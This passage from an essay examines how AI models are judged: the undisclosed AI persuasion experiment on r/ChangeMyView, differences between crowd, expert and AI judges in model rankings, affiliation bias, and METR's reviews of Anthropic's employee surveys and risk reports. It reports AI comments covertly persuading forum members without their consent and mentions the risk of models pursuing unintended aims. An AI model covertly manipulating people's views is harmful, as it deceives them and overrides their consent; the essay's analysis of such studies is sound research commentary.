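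The figures also omit more than half of the posts, because the researchers discarded any that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have led to a delta, the overall rate for AI would fall from about 15% to 7%, assuming that the three versions replied to similar numbers of posts. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone are unlikely to explain the result.

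The experiment shows that AI comments can persuade people who are not paid and don't know they are being studied. But it does not settle whether volunteers are unusually persuadable, because everyone on r/ChangeMyView has chosen to ask strangers to change their minds, and the forum's norms encourage them to admit when someone has. The general public may be much harder to persuade.

None of the people who received the comments had agreed to take part. The researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee, checked every comment for harmful content and planned to tell the community afterwards. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they protested that it had manipulated members without their consent and had broken the community's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that the test would not have been realistic if people had known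 about it, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. After the outcry they decided not to publish the study formally, so its results are available only in a short preliminary account.

Researchers could test the objection about volunteers without deceiving anyone. They could take a random sample of voters who have agreed to answer occasional surveys, offer a random half an unpaid, clearly labelled conversation with a chatbot, and later ask everyone about their opinions. Comparing the two halves, including the people who ignored the invitation, would measure the effect of making the chatbot available. The share who accepted would show how much of the problem is getting people to talk to the chatbot at all.

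## Whose preferences rank AI models

A preference test is less demanding for judges than a persuasion experiment because nobody has to change an opinion. Researchers use the judges' choices to rank AI models, and the order can depend on who voted. Customers use these rankings to decide what to buy, and developers use them to decide what to fix.

### From votes to a ranking

The simplest ranking lists models by win rate. This is fair only if they all face similar opponents, because otherwise a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones can finish above a good model that mostly meets strong ones. Many rankings therefore borrow the Elo system from chess, which takes the opponent into account. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to win this share of their comparisons:

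1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their head-to-head comparisons. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead to 76%.

Each vote then adjusts the ratings. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) adopted a version in which a model gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher. Other rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, a related method that uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that best predict them.

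Both methods average over everyone who voted. If two models each win half of their comparisons, every judge may find them equally good, or half the judges may always prefer one model while the other half always prefer the other.

### Two pools judge the same answers

Jha found two public collections in which different pools of judges had compared the same outputs. The larger, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

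The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the "expert verdict" often depends on how one resolves their disagreements. Jha avoided this problem by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed among themselves and so did the experts. Even there, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting "tie" as a verdict, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

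In the other collection, from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors (affiliated judges) and recruited experts rated some of the same outputs. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Yet changing the judges did not change the ranking in either collection. All six models stayed in the same order.

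Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which each pool is unanimous are probably the easier ones. Across all of MultiPref, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The low figure comes from counting every split verdict as a tie, which leaves few winners to compare. Across the full dataset, the pools' verdicts differed on about half the comparisons, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart.

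### Why the order did not change

Reversals can cancel out in a model's overall win rate. Suppose models X and Y are compared 1,000 times, and the crowd and the experts choose opposite winners in 92 of those comparisons. If the crowd prefers X in 50 of the 92 and Y in 42, X has only eight more wins with the crowd than with the experts. Its win rate differs by 0.8 percentage points between the two pools, although they chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons.

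In MultiPref, replacing the experts with the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places only if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap between them. Jha estimates that changing pools shifts such a gap with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these shifts follow a normal distribution, a pair that starts g points apart swaps with probability

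1 − Φ(g/2.6),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart, so g/2.6 is 0.31 and the chance of a swap was 38%. A pair 4.3 points apart would have a chance of only about 5%.

A longer ranking has more pairs of models that could swap places, and its models are usually closer together. Jha worked out what would happen if different numbers of models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates.

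| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

With six models, each of the five neighbouring pairs has a chance of a little over 6%, which gives 0.28 for the whole ranking. With ten models, each of the nine pairs has a chance of about 20%.

The figure of 0.28 is too low for the real ranking because its models were not evenly spaced. The gaps between them were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With these gaps, the same formula gives a chance of about 0.6, and the chance can't be less than the closest pair's 0.38. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. The match with the calculated figure is probably a coincidence, because the formula gives 0.28 only if the models are evenly spaced.

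The estimate of 2.6 points is also rough because it rests on six models. Some of the shift may be chance rather than a difference between crowdworkers and experts, since two separate groups of crowdworkers would also produce slightly different win rates. Still, the order stayed the same partly by luck, and different judges would almost certainly rank dozens of closely matched models differently.

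### Training on individual votes

Biases that cancel out in a ranking may still affect a model trained on the same votes. Suppose crowdworkers prefer the longer of two answers and experts don't, and that models X and Y write the longer answer equally often. The crowdworkers' preference helps X in some comparisons and Y in others, so the ranking stays the same. But in training, all of those votes reward length. A developer who trained on the crowdworkers' votes would get a wordier model than one who trained on the experts' votes, even though both groups ranked the existing models identically.

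This matters only if the disagreements follow a common pattern, because training would mostly average out random differences between the pools, just as a ranking does. Jha suggests that the disagreement carries over into training but did not train any models to test this.

Developers often replace people with an AI judge and check it by measuring how often it agrees with individual human verdicts. He tested three such models, two from Qwen and one from Google, and they agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A developer who hired crowdworkers for the check would therefore rate the AI judge as more accurate than a developer who hired experts would.

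These differences come from comparisons where the AI judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. When Jha included the rest, the differences shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. The order of the answers mattered more than the choice of pool. Swapping the answers reversed the AI judges' verdicts in 24% to 45% of comparisons. Developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, which could explain why they lean towards the crowd, but nobody has tested this.

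### What each pool rewards

Early evidence suggested that crowdworkers barely penalised false statements. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, some with deliberate flaws. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. The judges were 377 Mechanical Turk workers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the questions.

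Major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 Elo points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. By the Elo formula, a correct answer would beat one with major errors 59% of the time with the crowd and 83% with the experts. Shortening a correct answer from about 100 words to 50 lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd, so crowdworkers rated a short, correct answer below a longer one with major errors. The experts ranked the short, correct answer higher, but they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are much less precise.

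Expert and lay readers also differ when there is no factual error to find. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), people and AI models wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The expert readers were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which each group thought the AI's passage was better written.

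| Readers | AI given instructions and examples | AI also trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

With the ordinary chatbots, whether the AI won depended on who the readers were. After the extra training, both experts and the public preferred the AI, and the gap between them fell from about 30 points to 12. The gap therefore depends on the model, so one measurement can't be applied to all of them. The models were from 2024, and the gap might be different for current ones.

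*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is a related analysis of the writers' verdicts and those of 131 lay judges. Both groups had to explain their choices. The lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the writers paid more attention to narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them.

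The general readers agreed with each other barely more often than chance, but such low agreement is compatible with a real preference. If every reader independently has a 57% chance of choosing the AI, two readers will agree on only 51% of passages, yet the AI will have a clear lead over thousands of votes.

The experts' verdicts also need some caution, because the same 28 people wrote the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have recognised and liked a style that writing programmes teach. That can't fully explain their initial preference for the human passages, since they came to prefer the AI's once it had trained on the authors' books.

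Lay judges may also miss something they would care about. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Some replies went beyond comforting the person and endorsed their account of who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters both identified 30 instances of such endorsement. A majority of lay raters caught 18 of these (60%), although the researchers had asked them to look for it. Lay raters also found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

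The 60% has a wide margin of error, from 42% to 75%, and the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement. But both AI judges agreed with the trained raters more closely than the lay raters did, which is a counterexample to Jha's finding about AI judges. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* gives a similar example, in which experts and AI judges agreed and crowdworkers differed. Perhaps AI judges do better when identifying a defined behaviour than when saying which answer they prefer. The models also differed, so the task may not be the reason.

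### The voters on Arena

The best-known public ranking comes from votes by self-selected visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, who vote before learning which models wrote the answers. In January 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, but they may not be typical of people who use AI. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, acknowledges that the site's users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that they may type short questions to test the models instead of giving them real tasks.

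Outsiders can't easily check who Arena's voters are. The public record of its votes from 2023 and 2024 identifies each voter only by a code derived from a network address. It contains no ages or occupations, and someone who votes from home and from work may count as two people.

Voters have become more critical of the same models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share who said both were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

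Individual voters became harsher over time, so new arrivals did not cause all of this increase. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues think better models had raised everyone's expectations. They allowed for the difficulty and subject of the questions, but the record doesn't include the questions, so they can't fully rule out that people had started asking harder ones.

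The ranking was much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Comparisons are therefore safer than absolute ratings for combining votes from different years. But this stability concerns one kind of voter over time, and another kind might rank the models differently.

LMArena's own figures suggest that models rank differently among voters overall than on the hardest questions from expert users. *Studying the Frontier*, which uses LMArena data from December 2025, puts Grok 4.1 only five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 among all voters. On the hardest questions from expert users, Claude led by 105 points, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time.

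Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found something similar among its own contributors, who vote on models while using them for everyday work. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that software engineers rated Claude 4.5 models higher on coding tasks than other people did. Across all subjects, a voter's profession was related to their preferences even after the researchers accounted for the question's broad topic.

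In both cases, however, the experts asked their own questions. An engineer asking about a failing server and a beginner asking for a simple web page may prefer different models because the models differ at those tasks, even if the two people would agree about any given answer. Jha's comparison better isolates differences in judgment because both pools saw the same outputs. But the ranking from other engineers' questions is probably more useful to an engineer choosing a model, who will ask similar questions.

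Developers can also adapt their models to Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers had unequal access to data from the site. In its experiments, models trained on more of this data won more often on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely match Arena's ranking. A higher place on Arena may therefore partly reflect tuning to its voters' preferences.

### Voters chosen by age, ethnicity and politics

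Another approach is to recruit a more demographically diverse set of people and record who they are, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM, a collection of preferences published in 2024. But each PRISM conversation has only one participant, as Jha found when he tried to use the collection, so no two people judge the same answers. If two groups prefer different models, the reason could be their tastes or the topics they discussed.

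HUMAINE does this on a larger scale. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person chose a topic and messaged two unnamed models at least three times, sending both the same messages, before voting. The researchers estimated an overall rating for each of 28 models and adjustments for voters' age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the adjustments to match census figures.

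Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 96% probability of being the best by this measure. Rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

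These shifts may exaggerate how much people's preferences differ. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a small change in votes can move a model several places, as the swap calculation shows. The data for each group are also sparse, averaging only about five to seven comparisons for each of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 models. But the data are sparse for ethnic and political groups too, so the larger effect of age is probably real.

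As with PRISM, age groups may differ because they chose different topics. Researchers could test this by showing the same conversations to people of all ages.

Asking a broader sample also doesn't ensure that people can judge what they are asked about. HUMAINE's voters called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring up these qualities. The three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in their conclusion that developers should recruit carefully sampled participants. HUMAINE matched its voters' ages to the census, but they were still volunteers, like Arena's.

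### When judges disagree

Researchers can treat disagreement among judges as error. On this view, all judges measure the same thing imperfectly, so researchers should hire more of them and average the results. MultiPref assumed that judges within each group did not vary, but the experts in its study often disagreed with one another. Averaging also does not remove errors that most judges share.

Others regard disagreement as information. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should try to understand disagreement between experts, and cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between judges. If 60% of patients want brief answers from a medical chatbot and 40% want detailed ones, a majority vote favours brief answers for everyone.

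The usual remedy is to report results by group, as HUMAINE does. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found substantial differences between groups in Arena's data. But this method reveals disagreement only if preferences differ between the chosen groups. If a preference for brief answers is unrelated to age, ethnicity or politics, every group will show the same 60–40 split, and it will look as if everyone agrees. Reporting many groups also makes it likely that a few will differ by chance.

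Judges sometimes have to guess which answer is better because the question leaves out context. "Is coffee good for you?" has a different best answer for someone with high blood pressure, and a judge may not know who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test AI models, and three AI models agreed that more than half of the questions needed more context. Supplying that context raised agreement among human judges by about 3 to 5 percentage points and could change which of two models ranked higher. Missing context also affects judgments of code. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), some judges preferred a program that was faster in typical cases, while others cared about the slowest case. Both preferences are reasonable, and a customer could settle the question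 by saying which case mattered.

The gain from adding context was modest, so much of the disagreement must have other causes. Researchers could learn more by showing judges the same comparison again a few weeks later. If two experts who disagreed both repeat their verdicts, they probably have different standards. If they often reverse their own verdicts, much of their disagreement is noise, and averaging is the right response. Researchers could then point out any false statements in the answers and ask the judges to choose again. Judges who change their minds had missed an error, whereas those who keep their choice value something else more than accuracy, and a developer would have to decide whether to provide it.

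## Judges with ties to the developer or the study

Employees who prefer their own company's AI model may be right, may be used to its style, or may have taken the job because they already admired it. Affiliation bias is only the difference between an employee's verdict and the verdict the same person would give without the tie to the company.

A tie can bias a judge through money, since an employee who owns shares gains when her employer's model does well. Loyalty can have the same effect without any payment, as it probably did for the IBM researchers who rooted for Project Debater. Judges may also know which result the organisers hope for and settle doubtful cases that way without noticing. They may also fear that an unwelcome answer will delay a launch their colleagues have spent a year on or, if they are outside evaluators, that they won't be invited back.

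The direction of the bias depends on what judges are asked. A developer's staff have reason to overrate their model when comparing it with a rival's, but to underrate it when deciding whether it is capable enough to need expensive safety measures.

### Measuring the bias

A researcher can estimate affiliation bias by having two groups judge the same pairs of answers. Let a be the share of comparisons in which affiliated judges prefer their own company's product to a rival's, and let u be the share in which unaffiliated judges with the same expertise prefer that product. The estimate is

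a − u.

Judges with and without ties to the developer have to compare the same pairs of answers, because otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the questions. Making judges choose between two products' answers also helps, because an employee who gives everything high marks would look biased on a rating scale but cannot prefer both answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers at a company called North prefer its model to a rival's in 68% of comparisons, while the general public prefers North's model in 50%. Expertise and familiarity can explain part of this 18-point gap. If outside engineers of similar skill prefer North's model 58% of the time, 8 of the 18 points are associated with expertise. If outside engineers who have also used North's model daily for a year prefer it 62% of the time, another 4 points probably come from familiarity with its style. The remaining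 6 points could be affiliation bias.

Those 6 points may still partly reflect self-selection, because engineers who already liked North's model had more reason to apply there. Rejected applicants would be a better comparison in this respect, though some may resent the rejection. North could also ask people to compare the models before they apply and again after they join.

If South's engineers judge the same pairs and choose North's model 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the matched outsiders, their bias towards their own employer is 10 points. Without the outsiders, a researcher would see a 16-point gap between the two companies' engineers but could not tell how much each group's bias contributed to it.

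A study needs about 1,000 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point bias. Twenty engineers could produce 1,000 judgments by judging 50 pairs each, but judgments by the same engineer tend to resemble each other. If the average correlation between them is 0.05, the 1,000 judgments provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

### Experts who thought they had a side

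Random assignment removes self-selection because people do not choose their ties. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used it with psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers recruited 118 experienced experts by offering them a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent predators. In return, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting.

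The researchers then paid 108 experts to review the files of the same four offenders. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others to believe that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

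Both groups had the same kind of expertise, read the same files and were paid, and none of the experts had chosen a side. Payment itself therefore does not explain the difference, though payment by a particular side might. The experiment is strong evidence that a tie alone can change professional judgments, but an average difference does not show that every expert was biased.

The size of the effect among people who judge AI is harder to estimate. It could be smaller than in court, because an expert in an adversarial case may think a side has hired her to help it win, while an engineer who fills in a survey has no such role. But it could also be larger, because a career and a block of shares are a much stronger tie than one consulting job. The difference between the two instruments is probably the finding that applies best to judges of AI. Loyalty can have little effect on a verdict about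 whether a program passes its tests, but a large effect on one about whether a model could replace a junior colleague.

### Sponsored trials and favourite therapies

The evidence on sponsorship in medicine is mostly correlational, because companies decide which of their own products to test and researchers can seldom assign sponsors at random. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by makers of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. For example, if half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

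Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work, which would produce some of this difference without any bias. But Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias that standard checks of a study's methods could not explain. A sponsor can influence a study in many ways besides the measurements. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. An AI developer could similarly give its model an advantage by picking tasks that suit it, even if the judges comparing the answers were impartial.

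Much of the sponsorship effect is therefore not affiliation bias in the strict sense, because it need not involve a biased verdict. One finding is closer to affiliation bias because it concerns what people concluded from results they already had. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. If they agreed in 90% of the other studies, they would agree in only about 75% of the sponsored ones. This estimate comes from six papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true difference could be very small.

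Researchers who compare psychotherapies often favour one of them, sometimes because they developed it. Psychologists call this researcher allegiance. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* notes that double-blind trials are impossible in this field, which makes the problem hard to avoid. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes a meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues of 79 direct comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. They found that allegiance was more strongly associated with the outcome in studies with weaker methods.

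The association alone would not show that allegiance biases results, because researchers may favour a therapy after earlier trials have shown that it works. But in that case we would expect careful studies to show the association at least as clearly as careless ones. The pattern fits better with researchers taking more trouble over the therapy they favour. For instance, therapists may be more committed to that therapy and deliver the rival treatment half-heartedly.

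Bias from such ties doesn't require dishonesty. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas. It cites earlier research in which non-directive supportive therapy was as effective against depression as other psychological treatments after controlling for researchers' allegiance. It also describes trials in which each therapy is planned and supervised by its own supporters. AI developers could use this method when comparing their models with rivals', since engineers probably know more about getting good answers from their own models.

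### A survey of sixteen employees

Developers also ask their staff how capable a new model is, and the answers can affect safety decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research and development. The model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

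METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey in detail. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about their risks.

METR thought the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen this whether they thought the chance was 45% or zero, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing that the risk was substantial.

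The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. The introduction described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

According to METR, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledged that five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR objected that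 Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave one answer can distort a survey. Suppose that 30 out of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold and 70 think it does not, but a fifth of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Then 24 + 14 = 38 people say that the model meets it. If the company follows up with only those 38, the 14 who misread the question correct themselves, and the count falls to 24. Following up with everyone would also correct the 6 who mistakenly said that the model does not meet the threshold, giving the true figure of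 30.

The sample was also small. If 18% of Anthropic's staff thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of fifteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. A minority of that size could matter a great deal as a warning about danger, particularly if it included the people who had used the model most.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could. Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an additional answer option such as "<1% chance".

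Most of these faults would also distort a survey of outsiders. Unlike outsiders, though, the employees had a stake in the outcome, and their employer knew who had given each answer and could ask them to explain it. No comparable outsiders answered the same questions, so it is unknown how much these differences changed the employees' answers.

### When the flattering answer is a high one

Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates of how useful AI is in their own work. The Decoder reports that the median estimate among 130 employees surveyed in March 2026 was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12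 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a much lower figure for the company as a whole. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimate.

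The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because they answer different questions. Suppose that half of the time it takes to improve a model is staff work and half is waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

If the 12 is nevertheless too high, the tie to Anthropic may not be the reason. An experiment by METR in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. They were judging their own work, not an employer's product. The study had only 16 participants and used much older AI, but it suggests that outsiders make the same kind of mistake, so in the formula for affiliation bias, u may be too high as well as a.

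A larger survey shows how easily the effect of a tie to the study can be confused with the effect of knowledge. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the analysis.

METR suggested that its employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. They may also have overcorrected, or done work for which AI is less useful. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation. Loyalty to METR could also explain their low estimates, which agree with its best-known finding. A researcher could test this by recruiting outsiders who do similar work, telling a random half about the earlier experiment, and seeing whether that half's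 estimates fall to the level of those from METR's staff.

METR also suggested running a similar survey inside the major AI companies. If employees and outsiders with similar jobs answered the same questions about the same tools, the difference between their answers would be much more informative than the employees' answers alone. It would still not cleanly measure affiliation bias, because everyone would know whose model they were discussing. A clean measure would require engineers from several laboratories and outsiders of similar skill to compare unlabelled answers from all of the laboratories' models. Anthropic's surveys instead asked staff about the company's own models by name.

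### Why developers ask their own staff

Developers have good reasons to use staff as judges. Some models are never released, and others stay internal for months before release, so employees may be the only people who have used them. Employees also know what an entry-level researcher at the company does, which an outsider would have to guess. Developers may also worry that outsiders will learn methods that could help competitors.

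The first two reasons justify using what staff know, but not necessarily letting them give the verdict. An employee can report how a model failed at a particular task, and someone without a stake can decide how serious the failure was. Anthropic privately gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made, along with benchmark results and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence that the risk was low. Insiders chose the examples, so the selection could still be biased, but an outsider can examine a described mistake much more easily than the answer "unlikely".

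METR has also proposed surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may have a more realistic view than individual engineers. These respondents might know more about the subject, but their ties might be no weaker. For example, a manager who has promised her superiors that AI will speed up her team may have more reason than her engineers to believe that it has.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because it limits what outsiders can check. In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. According to Brinsa, the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential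 version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, even a slight bias can determine what a company reports. This is a reason to have outsiders make the judgment, even if the insiders are honest and better informed.

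### Outside evaluators have ties too

Anthropic has begun giving outsiders some of the access that only staff used to have. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, as well as company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese-language *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

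METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations. But developers give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for AI use, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR needs continued access to do its main job, and according to Bot Mutiny, it has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect this access in future.

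Personal ties are also common in a small field. During the October assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

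Gyges argues that METR could not meet the independence rules for accountants who audit companies. For example, an accountant who has lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

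This objection is right that METR has no formal power. A company that promises not to veto a report can still decline to invite the evaluators back. But this does not show that METR's judgments are biased, and its published criticisms are some evidence that they are not. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto that review and did not use it.

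Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about the level of risk in all three of its reviews of the company's 2026 risk reports, from May, October and November. The conclusion may well have been correct each time. But an evaluator who wanted to keep a good relationship with a company might also criticise its reasoning freely while hesitating to call its models dangerous. The reviews alone cannot rule this out.

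The terms of METR's work changed during the year, and not always in the direction of letting the public see more.

| METR's publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on automated research, May 2026 | February risk report and some internal documents | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the August risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
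| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | About eleven weeks of access to internal data, plus staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the May review, METR said it wanted to end companies' general right of veto and limit their control to redactions. By November, METR also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These are useful minimum standards because readers at least learn that they are taking something on trust. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

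Deeper access gave METR better evidence but made its conclusions harder for anyone else to check. METR's independence therefore mattered more in November than in May, when a reader who distrusted its review could examine most of its arguments about the survey directly.

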